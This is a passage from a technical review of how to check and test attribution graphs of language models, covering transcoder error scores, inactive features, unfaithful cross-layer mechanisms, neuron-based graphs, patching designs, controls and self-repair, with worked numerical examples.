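where Δerror_ℓ is the change in the error at layer ℓ, J_ℓ is the frozen Jacobian that carries it to the target, and e_t is the target's encoder vector. If the changed errors lie at several positions, we sum over those too. In the example, this gives a fall of 0.2 for G and 0.4 for H. If the sum is small compared with the path in question, holding the errors constant did little harm.

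### Completeness and replacement scores

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to describe how much of a graph comes from error nodes. *Completeness* is the share of each node's input that comes from features and tokens, averaged over nodes and weighted by their influence on the logits. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) explains that *replacement* is the share of the influence on the logits that runs from the prompt's tokens through features alone. Because each node's inputs add up to one, all the remaining influence starts at error nodes.

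The 18-layer model completes "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". The graph for this prompt, built with the largest cross-layer transcoder, has a completeness score of 0.80, meaning that features and tokens supply four-fifths of the input to the important nodes. Its replacement score is 0.61, because about two-fifths of the influence on the answer traces back to error nodes. Completeness partly counts a path that is mostly explained, while replacement excludes whatever part of a signal enters through an error node.

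The scores are not always comparable. *Turn-Averaged SAEs* found that both rose as conversations grew from two turns to six, for reasons that remain unclear. On Neuronpedia, subgraph scores count only the features someone has grouped, according to the glossary of *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025). A low score may mean the user left many features out of the diagram, even if the transcoder reconstructed the layers well.

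Both scores measure how much the errors contributed on the original run, not how the errors respond to an intervention, so a graph with high scores can still omit an important mediator.

The transcoders' average reconstruction error gives a rough idea of how much they miss. The normalized error was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model's largest transcoder and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku's. The 18-layer model and its replacement model agreed on the top prediction 50% of the time, while *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. Much of this gap may come from the choice of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only tokens that the model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, to exclude easy cases, whereas the 98.7% figure comes from prompts written for that study's own memory tasks.

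An average is also a poor guide to an unusual prompt. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for password-stealing malware with scrambled letters and misplaced capitals, it refused. In the graph, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what activated the refusal features. This didn't surprise them, since a transcoder is likely to do badly on text so unlike its training data. A reader could still use this graph to study how the refusal features affect the answer, but not to claim that Haiku refused because it recognised a particular word.

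Even in a graph with good scores, one missing feature can break a chain and hide everything before it. It is therefore worth checking how much of the input to each feature on the claimed path comes from error nodes.

### Features that were off

In the earlier example, feature A contributes 0.5 directly to feature C and supports feature B, which contributes another 0.7. The paths predict that removing A lowers C by 1.1. We now add a feature D with the same threshold as B, 0.5. D receives 0.9 from a token and −1.0 from A, and feeds C with a weight of 1.0. Its preactivation is −0.1, so it is off and has no node in the graph.

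| | A | B | D | C's preactivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Remove A | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Removing A switches B off, as before, but it also releases D. C falls by only 0.3, although nothing in the graph has changed.

Adding D's node to the graph would only partly solve the problem. D's incoming edges would correctly show that A suppresses it. But the edge from D to C would be zero, because D's activation is zero. D's influence score would also be zero, so pruning would remove the node again. We need the weight from D to C to see how D could affect C.

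The local replacement model does contain D, along with every other inactive feature. If we rerun that model without A, we get the correct fall of 0.3 and can list the features that have switched on. This check takes little compute and works for any claim about removing a feature. Ameisen and colleagues suggest searching more broadly for inactive features that are "one ablation away" from being active. That search would miss a feature that two others suppress independently, because removing only one of them would leave it off.

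*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) measured how often such switches happen in small Pythia models. Setting one sparse autoencoder feature to zero changed which features were active one layer later in 74% to 89% of cases, depending on the model and layers. In those cases, the features that switched on or off accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in activations. Scaling a feature down by a tenth changed which features were active in only 19% to 25% of cases.

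These autoencoders use TopK, which keeps only a fixed number of the highest-scoring features, so when one feature drops out, another can take its place. With an ordinary ReLU, at least one feature crossed zero in 69% of cases, but these crossings accounted for just 5% of the squared change because activations rise smoothly from zero. The JumpReLU features in Ameisen and colleagues' graphs also jump when they switch on, but the number of active features isn't fixed, so neither set of figures applies directly to them.

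Li also tested a correction, the *margin graph*, which applies the predicted change to every feature's score, including inactive ones, and then selects the active features again. On one pair of autoencoders, this lowered the median error in the predicted activations from 0.739 to 0.121, where 1 is the error from predicting no change at all. But it made predictions of the model's choice between singular and plural verbs less accurate. When converted back into the model's activations, the features that switched on or off added up to a larger change than the model itself made. A newly active feature is therefore a reason to test the underlying model, but does not by itself show that the output will change. For the numbers of interventions Li timed, rerunning the model was also faster than using the margin graph.

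### Explaining why something didn't happen

Inactive features matter most when the claim is about an absence. In Haiku, features for known people and for questions with known answers suppress "can't answer" features. Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because the "can't answer" features are off, but a standard graph of the answer doesn't show them. Removing the Michael Jordan features could therefore change the answer partly by letting the "can't answer" features switch on, even though the graph shows no such path.

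Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing questions about Jordan with questions about "Michael Batkin", an unknown name, and examining every feature active on at least one of the two prompts. The choice of contrast determines what this method can find. A made-up name reveals features that respond to not recognising someone, while a tennis player's name might reveal inactive features for other sports. To explain why a model didn't do something, researchers should therefore include a prompt on which it did.

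Combining graphs from many prompts does not remove the problem. Many of the raw connections between features never matter in practice because the features they join are never active together. Researchers can filter these out by keeping only pairs that are often active together. But a feature that reliably suppresses another will rarely be active at the same time as it, so the filter also removes the inhibitory connections that explain why a feature is inactive.

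### The same outputs from a different mechanism

A transcoder can reconstruct a layer perfectly and still misrepresent how the layer works. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows this with a layer that takes the absolute value of each of its inputs:

y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

A transcoder trained on random inputs usually finds these two features for each coordinate. Olah then mixed in many copies of one input, p, which is 1 in the first three coordinates and 0 everywhere else. When p made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an additional feature:

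y += p × ReLU(λ(p · x) − b)

This feature responds to p as a whole and outputs p, although the layer treats p like any other input. Training penalises feature activity, and this feature lowers the penalty because the transcoder can represent p with one active feature instead of three. Whether such a feature formed depended on the amount of repetition multiplied by the strength of the penalty.

With λ = 1 and b = 2, the feature outputs p correctly, but a small change to the input shows how it differs from the real layer. If we lower the input's first coordinate from 1 to 0.9, the feature's activation falls to 0.9, and so do all three outputs. The real layer would lower only the first output. A graph of this transcoder would have edges from each of the three inputs to all three outputs, and six of those nine edges would be false.

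Olah's proposed remedy is to compare Jacobians, which record how each output responds to a small change in each input. For a ReLU layer, the Jacobian depends on the weights and on which neurons are active, but not on how the neurons are ordered or scaled. During training, one can penalise the difference

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

or estimate it cheaply by multiplying both matrices by random vectors. In the toy model, this penalty removed the false feature, although some of the other features remained slightly distorted.

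Olah presents the work as preliminary and gives two reasons for caution. First, a transcoder could satisfy the penalty with features that have large weights but are barely active, which would change the Jacobian while contributing little to the output. Second, a perfect match may be undesirable. If a model spreads one concept over ten neurons that also represent other things, the layer's Jacobian will contain small responses related to those other things, which a good explanation should leave out.

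The comparison is also a useful check on an existing transcoder. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found a cosine similarity of about 0.3 between the two Jacobians in Google's Gemma 3 4B, where 1 would mean they point in exactly the same direction. Nearly all the agreement came from what they call neuron features, which are transcoder features whose encoder and decoder both closely match a single neuron. The remaining features reached only about 0.05 on their own.

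Because of superposition, we shouldn't read 0.3 to mean that 70% of the mechanism is wrong. Shabalin and Piotrowski also measured responses only to very small changes, not to removing whole features. But they found other signs that the remaining features are partly arbitrary. Those features were less likely to reappear when they retrained the transcoder from a different random starting point, and in TopK transcoders they often stayed close to their initial random directions. If a claim depends on one such feature, it is worth checking whether a second transcoder also finds it.

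### When a direct edge hides a step

Cross-layer transcoders have an additional way to diverge from the model, because a feature in an early layer can write directly to the outputs of later layers. In a one-week project, a group of researchers built a toy network to test whether this lets the transcoder skip steps. The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is +1 or −1 and XOR means that exactly one of the two is +1. Its first layer contains four neurons:

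e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

Its second layer combines them:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If both XORs are true, two of the first-layer neurons output 1 and i is 1. Otherwise, i is 0. The network must therefore complete the first step before the second.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. With a strong enough penalty on activity, it reproduced both layers perfectly using eight features, all in the first layer. Four of them each responded to one of the input combinations that make the whole expression true, and the other four detected that one of the XORs was false. Together they formed a lookup table that wrote the final answer directly into the second layer's output. Per-layer transcoders, which cannot write to later layers, correctly learned a second-layer feature that reads e, f, g and h.

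Suppose we now stop the second layer from reading the first layer's output. The real network can no longer compute the answer, but the cross-layer transcoder predicts that nothing will change. Its graph has an edge that runs from a first-layer feature to the answer without passing through any later feature. In mediation analysis terms, this edge is a direct effect in the replacement model but represents an indirect effect in the underlying model.

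The researchers trace this behaviour to the training penalty, which depends on the length of all a feature's decoder vectors joined together. When an active feature writes to additional layers, the penalty grows only slightly. Writing equally strongly to four layers makes that length twice as great as writing to one, whereas the lengths for four separate features would add up to four times as much. TopK puts no penalty on the decoders, so it doesn't penalize writing to extra layers.

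They then looked for the same tendency in language models. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders trained in a matched setup had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all of the contribution to the top prediction in cross-layer graphs came from features in the first two layers, while in per-layer graphs the features' contribution grew steadily with depth. We would expect both results if cross-layer transcoders skip steps, but also if they correctly merge repeated features into their earliest occurrence.

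In one case study, Gemma-2-2B has memorised the MIT software licence and predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". In the per-layer graph, this prediction comes from features for forms of "sell" combined with features for lists of present-tense verbs. Reversing the verb features with modest strength changed the prediction to "selling", and the same features had a similar effect on an invented licence. The cross-layer graph had no counterpart to these verb features and linked the answer mostly to individual words and very general features in the first two layers. The per-layer graph therefore suggests that the model uses general grammar with a memorised correction, while the cross-layer graph suggests pure memorisation.

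The experiment on the invented licence is good evidence that the verb features affect the underlying model. It doesn't show that the per-layer graph is right about everything else, and the researchers acknowledge that per-layer transcoders might have added an intermediate step that the underlying model doesn't have. The two Gemma transcoders also came from different training projects, so their graphs may differ partly for reasons other than writing across layers.

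### Does a skipped step matter?

Readers raised several objections to this work. One reader asked for inputs, such as values other than +1 and −1, on which the cross-layer transcoder and the toy network give different answers, because a false mechanism is dangerous when it makes false predictions about new cases. The researchers called this a good test but did not accept it as a definition of faithfulness. They argued that two programs can both multiply correctly in every case, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school, and an explanation that confuses them is still wrong. The reader replied that such a difference matters only if it leads to wrong predictions.

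Which of them is right depends on the claim. If the claim is only about the answer to a new prompt, a mechanism that predicts every answer correctly is good enough. But a claim that an effect travels through a particular intermediate feature also implies what will happen if someone blocks that feature. The two multiplication programs always give the same final answers, but they would respond differently if interrupted halfway.

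Another reader pointed out that a single layer could compute the toy function, and asked whether it mattered that the transcoder used only one. The researchers answered that the network uses two layers, and that a transcoder is meant to help us learn how the model solved the task. The same reader thought the licence example showed only that the transcoder had missed a feature. The researchers agreed that it had, but argued that the training penalty makes such omissions systematic, and said they were working on more cases.

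One respondent had already tried the researchers' preferred fix, penalizing a feature separately for each layer it writes to, on transcoders for Qwen 3. It made little difference to how active features were distributed across layers. This result is a reason to doubt either the fix or the explanation behind it, but informal tests on one family of models can't settle the question.

Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest, on preliminary evidence, that the connections across layers in cross-layer transcoders don't reflect the model's computation. In the two open transcoders they studied, the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron (correlations from −0.59 to −0.93). But a feature that correctly combined the outputs of neurons in several layers would also resemble no single neuron, so this result doesn't show whether the transcoder skipped steps or merged them legitimately.

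### The case for cross-layer features

Cross-layer transcoders remain popular because they make the paths in attribution graphs much shorter. For one analogy about capital cities, Ameisen and colleagues report an average path length of 2.3 with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. Shorter paths are easier to read and have fewer points where a missing feature could interrupt them.

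They may also explain most of the difference in replacement scores. For the "telephone" prompt, the per-layer graph has a completeness of 0.78, almost the same as the cross-layer graph's 0.80, but its replacement score is only 0.37, compared with 0.61. If features and tokens supply a fixed share of the input at every step, the share of influence that reaches the end without meeting an error is roughly that number raised to the power of the path length. With the path lengths from the analogy, this gives:

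0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60

0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40

The calculation is rough because it combines scores from one prompt with path lengths from another. But it suggests that the cross-layer graph may score higher mainly because it has fewer steps, and a transcoder that skipped some of the model's real steps would score higher for the same reason. A higher replacement score is therefore weak evidence that a graph shows the right mechanism.

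Running the replacement model may not decide the matter either. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) compared the two types in an image model and found very similar classification performance. Both stayed close to the original model when they replaced only late layers, but got worse when they replaced all the layers for every image patch.

Ameisen and colleagues recognise the risk. In their per-layer graph for "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and then the Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other over several layers. Their cross-layer graph doesn't show this exchange. If the exchange also happens in the underlying model, the cross-layer graph is unfaithful on this point, even though it collapses the repeated Copenhagen features as intended.

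We can test whether a direct edge hides a step by splitting its weight by the layer that the source writes to. If most of the weight comes from the source's own layer, the edge skips little. If it comes from later layers, we stop the later MLP from reading what the earlier MLP wrote and check whether the later one still makes its contribution. If it does, the layers were working in parallel, and a single feature describes them well. If it doesn't, we compare the directions that the two layers wrote. Similar directions suggest that the later layer was amplifying the same concept, while very different ones suggest that it turned one concept into another, in which case the "direct" edge stands for a path with at least one more step.

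### Graphs built on the model's own neurons

Another solution is to do without the transcoder. *ADAG*, published in April 2026, builds its graphs from MLP neurons, using a method from *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Neurons are part of the model itself, so there is no reconstruction error and no risk that transcoder training has produced a feature the model doesn't have. Researchers can also set a neuron's value directly instead of adding a decoder vector.

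Neurons give better results than their reputation suggests. In a test of subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues set all but about 200 neurons to their average values, and the model kept nearly all of its preference for the correct verb. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they obtained 257 important neurons and picked out 23 that fell into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital", much like those in Anthropic's graph for Claude. ADAG found similar groups automatically. Switching off the group labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%.

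These graphs give up some of the exactness of transcoder edges. A neuron in a modern gated MLP multiplies two signals together, one of which first passes through a smooth nonlinear function called SiLU:

activation = g × σ(g) × u

Here g and u are weighted sums of the layer's input, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Arora and colleagues freeze σ(g) at its original value and halve the gradient through the product, the correction that Edin and colleagues had used for attention scores. The contributions then add up to the neuron's activation, but they no longer equal the effects of removing each source.

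For example, if g = 2 and u = 3, the neuron's activation is about 5.28. A source that supplies half of both signals gets an edge of 2.64, but removing it leaves g = 1 and u = 1.5, which lowers the activation by 4.19, to 1.10. So although the neuron is part of the original model, the edge into it estimates a direct effect less accurately than an edge into a transcoder feature's preactivation does in the local replacement model.

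A reader should also check whether the edges in such a graph include indirect effects. Arora and colleagues compute direct effects by treating the MLP layers between two neurons as constants, and estimate total effects by letting gradients pass through those layers. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026), which traces how a reasoning model differs from the model it was trained from, deliberately lets its edges pass through the original model's MLP layers. Such an edge already includes indirect effects, so adding other paths between the same nodes could count some effects twice.

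Neuron graphs share other gaps with transcoder graphs. ADAG freezes attention patterns and normalization and keeps only neurons whose contribution exceeds a threshold, so a neuron that another has suppressed to nearly zero drops out of the graph, just as D did. The many small contributions ADAG discards play the same role as error nodes, but anyone can still inspect them.

The main drawback of using neurons instead of transcoder features is that they are harder to interpret. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, which is why ADAG groups and labels them automatically. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons were about as interpretable as transcoder features when strongly active, but less so over their full range. For specific two-word phrases, the best-matching transcoder feature responded most strongly to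 the phrase itself in 75.6% of cases, compared with close to zero for neurons. In Gemma 3 4B, three neurons with mixed meanings were active for the Russian word for "red", and transcoder features combined them into cleaner features for the colour.

The choice between neurons and features matters less in later layers, where many features closely match a single neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 per-layer transcoders and found that, in all but one, these neuron features made up at least 40% of the nodes in the last third of the graph's layers. A researcher can compare the encoder and decoder of any feature in a claim with the neurons in the same layer. If one neuron closely matches both, intervening on that neuron tests the claim on a part of the model that exists whether or not the transcoder is right.

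## Designing an intervention that could refute the graph

An intervention tests an attribution graph only if at least one possible result would contradict it. Many natural experiments fail this requirement because they freeze so much of the model that it cannot respond differently from the graph. Suppose we want to test whether the Michael Jordan features raise the "basketball" logit through the basketball features. We have to make five decisions:

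1. Choose the source, the targets and the predicted size of the effect. Here the source is the group of Michael Jordan features, and the targets are the basketball features and the logit. To get the predicted size, we make the planned change in the local replacement model and rerun it.
2. Choose how to change the source. We can set it to zero, to its value on another prompt, or to a multiple of its original value.
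3. Choose which parts of the underlying model may respond.
4. Choose controls, meaning other features to change in the same way and other outcomes that should stay the same.
5. Write down, before running anything, which results would count against the graph.

Rerunning the local replacement model gives a better prediction than the graph's influence scores. In the image model studied in *DifFRACT*, pairs of nodes with similar influence scores had measured effects that differed by a factor of ten or more.

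### Changing a feature that writes to many layers

A cross-layer feature contributes to the outputs of many MLP layers. Ameisen and colleagues warn that removing it by subtracting its contribution at each of those layers as the model runs can count its effect twice.

Suppose a feature contributes 1 to the outputs of layers 2, 3 and 4, and layers 3 and 4 each copy the output of the layer before. Removing the feature should lower each output by 1, or 3 in total. If we subtract 1 from layer 2's output, layer 3's output also falls by 1. Subtracting another 1 at layer 3 increases that drop to 2. Layer 4 copies the drop of 2, and subtracting 1 there increases it to 3. The three drops add up to 6, twice the correct amount.

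Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching:

1. Run the underlying model on the original prompt and record its MLP outputs and attention patterns.
2. Choose a range of layers. For each layer ℓ in the range, calculate a new MLP output:

   new output_ℓ = old output_ℓ + (M − 1) × a × d_ℓ

Here, a is the feature's activation, d_ℓ is its decoder vector for that layer, and M is the steering factor. A factor of 0 removes the feature, and −1 reverses it.
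3. Run the model again with the attention patterns fixed at their recorded values and the MLP outputs in the range fixed at their new ones. Let the MLP layers after the range respond normally.

In the example, a range from layer 2 to layer 4 gives the correct total of 3. But MLP layers inside the range cannot respond to the change, so a range that covers the whole model tests nothing. A range that stops at layer 2 omits the feature's contributions to layers 3 and 4, and we recover those contributions only if the later layers derive them from layer 2. So no single range is certain to capture a feature's entire effect.

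Iterative patching lets the features inside the range respond:

1. Change the source feature and update the first layer output that it affects.
2. Use the transcoder's encoder to recompute the features that read from the changed residual stream.
3. Use the decoders to turn the new feature values into layer outputs, and repeat for the next layer.
4. At the end of the range, put the resulting residual stream into the underlying model and run the remaining layers.

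This includes the knock-on effects inside the range but calculates them with the transcoder, so agreement with the graph inside the range is weak evidence about the real MLP layers. Repeated encoding and decoding can also produce cascading errors, and Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for testing edges. The circuit-tracer library uses iterative patching by default and offers constrained and direct-effects patching as options, according to Hanna and colleagues, so anyone who tests a graph with the library should choose the method deliberately and report it.

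### Why direct edges nearly always pass

With attention frozen, an experiment on the underlying model repeats the calculation behind a direct edge, so it is almost certain to confirm that edge. Ameisen and colleagues add in their appendix that confirmation is guaranteed if the constrained patching range ends where the target feature reads the residual stream, since every MLP output between the source and target features is then fixed. If the range ends earlier, the MLP layers between its end and the target can add effects of their own, but the direct contribution still reaches the target. This is true regardless of the transcoder's quality, so even an edge between two meaningless features would pass the test.

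Suppose feature A excites feature B, which excites a third feature, C. Inhibiting A changes the input to the MLP layer at B's position. C then changes as the graph predicts only if the real MLP layer's output changes in the way B's decoder specifies. The transcoder imitates this response and could have got it wrong, so only knock-on effects like the change in C test the graph.

The Michael Jordan graph also has direct edges from the Michael Jordan features to the "basketball" logit, so part of the logit's fall is nearly forced too. Suppose the local replacement model predicts a fall of 3, of which 1 comes from the direct edges. A measured fall of 1 would then count against the path through the basketball features, even though it would satisfy a prediction that the logit would fall by some unspecified amount.

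The table shows what we can learn from other choices.

| Design | What an unexpected result can refute | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Attention frozen, MLP outputs in between held | Very little, since a mismatch probably comes from normalization or a mistake in the calculation | Whether later layers respond as the graph predicts |
| Attention frozen, later MLP layers free | The predicted knock-on effects | Effects through attention patterns |
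| Attention free, MLP outputs in between held | The assumption that attention patterns don't change the direct effect | Knock-on effects through MLP layers |
| Attention and later MLP layers free | The predicted total effect (conclusion 2) | Which path carried the effect |
| One feature changed | The claim that the effect depends on this feature | Whether similar features can replace it |
| A group changed together | The claim that the group matters | Which members matter |

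Freezing attention is appropriate for testing whether the graph describes the MLP computation correctly, but testing a prediction about what the model will do requires leaving attention free. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) leaves it free and argues that this makes its positive results stronger evidence, because freezing attention would force some direct effects by construction.

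### Path patching

Even with everything free, the total effect doesn't show which path carried it. Path patching does, and it works on the underlying model. The original version, in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), measures how one attention head (the sender) affects another component (the receiver):

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a changed one.
2. Rerun the original prompt with the sender's output from the changed prompt, holding all other attention heads at their original values. Record what the receiver would compute.
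3. Rerun the original prompt once more, inserting only the receiver's recorded value, and measure the answer.

Any change in the answer must have travelled from the sender to the receiver without passing through another head. But the MLP layers in between recompute their outputs, so a path that counts as direct here may pass through several of them. The intermediate nodes in an attribution graph are MLP features, so to test one of its edges, we would also have to hold the MLP outputs fixed.

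Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. They rewrite the network so that every path from input to output has its own copy of the input. For a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, and residual connections around both, this gives

output = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

Normally all four copies of x contain the same prompt. If we put a different prompt into x₃ alone, we change only the path that runs through f₀ and then f₁. The resulting change in the output is Pearl's path-specific effect.

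In this framework, a hypothesis is a list of the paths that matter. The test feeds another prompt into all the remaining paths, and the hypothesis predicts that the output won't change. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues summarise the result as

proportion explained = 1 − (average change from replacing the remaining paths) / (average change from replacing all the paths under study)

They tried this on the standard explanation of induction, the copying mechanism behind the "Aunt Sally" example, in a two-layer model without MLPs. The explanation scored 28.2%, where 0% is no better than assuming that the induction heads don't matter, which showed that it was incomplete. They then allowed heads in the first layer to pass on information about the token at their own position. This raised the score to 48.6%, so the test also helped them find some of what was missing.

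We can use path patching on the Michael Jordan graph to replace only the path through the basketball features, which shows whether that path matters. We can also test whether the published diagram is sufficient by replacing every path outside it.

The score can mislead when the model is usually right and very confident, because replacing all the paths then does so much damage that even a poor hypothesis scores close to 100%. It can also mislead when researchers average the model's loss over prompts before comparing, because improvements on some prompts offset worse results on others.

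### Estimating interventions with gradients

Patching requires at least one run for each component. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the language model Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations that someone could patch. Attribution patching estimates all these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass:

estimated effect = (new value − old value) × gradient of the output with respect to that value

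*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) identifies two situations in which this method overlooks important components, one of which is saturated attention. Suppose a head attends to two positions, and one scores 6 higher than the other, which gives it a weight of 0.998. A patch that removes this difference lowers the weight to 0.5. But the softmax is almost flat at the starting point, so the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.015.

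The other is cancellation. Suppose a component has a direct effect of 5 and an indirect effect of −4.5, for a total of 0.5. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 0.05, a tenth of the true value.

Kramár and colleagues corrected the estimates for saturation by recomputing the attention weights before applying the gradient. To reduce cancellation, they blocked the gradient through one layer at a time and averaged the sizes of the resulting estimates. They still recommend checking the highest-ranked components with real patches, and patching random subsets of the rest to estimate what the method may have missed.

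In 2026, *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* compared gradient-based edges with 36,000 interventions on a 7-billion-parameter model. The predicted and measured effects almost always had the same sign, but their correlation weakened as conversations grew longer. The comparison covered only the 40 strongest edges in each graph, so it could not reveal large effects that the gradients had missed. Gradients are therefore useful for deciding which interventions to run but can't replace them.

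### Choices that can flatter a graph

Ameisen and colleagues typically try several layer ranges and report the one with the largest effect. Searching is reasonable because constrained patching requires a range and none is sure to capture the whole effect. But choosing the largest of many results favours the hypothesis. It is better to use the graph to choose the range in advance, or to publish the results for every range tried.

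The "National Digital Analytics Group" experiment shows how to turn the choice of layer range into a test. In the graph, the "Analytics" features support the answer "DAG" mostly through features in layer 13 and beyond. The effect of suppressing them should therefore level off as the end of the range approaches layer 13, then shrink, because a longer range prevents the intermediate features from responding. A curve with a different shape would have been evidence against the graph.

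Steering strength raises a similar problem. Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values, rather than zero, before the model's predictions changed meaningfully. They suspect that their interventions capture only part of a mechanism even when the graph is right. For example, reversing the "say _A" group in the acronym graph had only a minor effect, but multiplying it by −5 had a clear one. That group contains a single feature, compared with six in the "say D_" group, and it acts on the answer indirectly.

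This explanation is plausible, but transcoder features never have negative activations in normal operation. A strong enough intervention may also change the answer for reasons unrelated to the graph. We should therefore begin with a factor of zero, report results at several strengths, and change the control features by the same amounts.

Birardi and Paulo adjusted the strength of their intervention after seeing the result. They tried to change Gemma-2-2B's answer, for example from one state capital to another, by suppressing one group of features and amplifying another by a factor of 20. When this failed, they tried other factors and stopped at the first success. Most successes came at factors near 2.4 or 6.9. They ran the same search on their control groups, which makes the comparison fairer, but the success rate doesn't show how often any fixed factor would work.

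Grouping features by hand also lets researchers choose groups that favour the graph. Ameisen and colleagues group features because many have similar roles and each contributes only part of the effect. They tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groups they needed to illustrate their claims. They generally want the features in a group to promote one another and to have effects of the same sign on later nodes. A group chosen this way is more likely to behave as the diagram shows, so researchers should finalize the groups before they intervene.

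Birardi and Paulo assign features to groups using explicit rules based on how each feature responds to a few related prompts. This removes most case-by-case judgement, although they adjusted the rules' thresholds on pilot examples.

### Controls and a criterion for failure

Many large changes to a model's activity will lower the probability of its original answer, so testing whether a particular group of features matters requires comparing it with other groups. Birardi and Paulo drew random groups matched to the labelled groups by the number of features in each layer, excluding features from groups related to the concepts under test. In three of their four subject areas, the random groups suppressed the original answer more than the labelled groups did, but they rarely produced the intended new answer.

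A fall in the "basketball" logit is therefore weak evidence by itself. A more demanding test is to predict that the model will answer "tennis" when the Michael Jordan features are replaced with those for a tennis player. Random damage is unlikely to produce that result.

Birardi and Paulo's other control takes the most influential features in the graph, whatever their labels, until their combined influence matches that of the labelled group. This tests whether the labels add information beyond the influence scores. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) used a simpler control for an image model, adding as much noise to the same number of features outside the circuit as to those inside it. Adding noise inside the circuit did more damage. But the method had picked the circuit's features for their high flow scores, so the comparison supports the choice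 of features more than the connections between them.

For attribution graphs, it would also make sense for the control to match the size of the change at each layer. Ten strongly active features add much more to the residual stream than ten weak ones, so a control that matches only the number of features may be too easy to beat.

We also need targets that should not change. In the Michael Jordan graph, the features for sport belong to a parallel path, so suppressing the Michael Jordan features should affect them much less than it affects the basketball features. If both groups drop sharply, the intervention is probably too strong or too broad to test the path.

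The criterion for success has to match the graph's predictions. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) counts a connection as validated if removing one feature changes another's average activation by at least two standard deviations in either direction. Ignoring the direction suited that study, which tested only whether a low-compute method could find large effects. An attribution graph gives every edge a sign, so a large effect in the wrong direction should count against the graph.

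For the Michael Jordan claim, we might require three results:

- Beyond the part due to the direct edges, the logit falls by at least half the predicted amount.
- The total fall is larger than for 95 of 100 matched random groups.
- The sport features keep most of their activation.

These thresholds are arbitrary, but setting them in advance prevents us from inventing an explanation for whatever happens. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a final 6 in 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 98, which we might be tempted to explain by saying it added 9 to 9. By that explanation, suppressing the final 9 should have given 92, from 6 plus 6, but the model answered 91.

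### When nothing happens

If we suppress the Michael Jordan features and the "basketball" logit doesn't fall, conclusion 2 is wrong for that intervention. The edges may still be right, because the answer may have another sufficient cause, as in Mueller's example of the two rocks, or other parts of the model may compensate. *The Hydra Effect* reports that removing one attention layer can cause another layer to take over part of its work. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network and so might have encouraged backups.

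Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured compensation for individual attention heads on ordinary text. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the correct logit, but replacing its output lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for 0.3. They found compensation in several model families, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes replacing a head's output raised the logit.

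Possibly 30% of this compensation came from normalization alone. If S is the final denominator before the change and S′ the one after it, then with nothing else responding

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and removing the head reduces the denominator enough to scale everything up by 2%. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31, so the measured drop is more than a third smaller than the head's contribution.

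The replacement value also matters. For one head in a 160-million-parameter model, Rushing and Nanda looked at the tokens where its direct effect was largest. The denominator shrank on all of them when they set the head's output to zero, and on 91% when they replaced it with the head's output on other text. These figures describe attention heads, so they don't show how much compensation to expect for transcoder features.

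If compensation could explain away every failed prediction, no experiment could refute a graph. Anyone who proposes compensation should identify the component responsible and show that it changes when we suppress the source. Holding that component at its original value should then restore the missing effect. This test should hold as few components fixed as possible, because freezing everything after the source would leave only the direct effect, which is nearly guaranteed.

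An intervention can also change how the model uses the information under test. At Brown University, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's CoT*, studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, as it added three-digit numbers in written steps. They changed a digit in one step and checked whether the result of that step changed to match:

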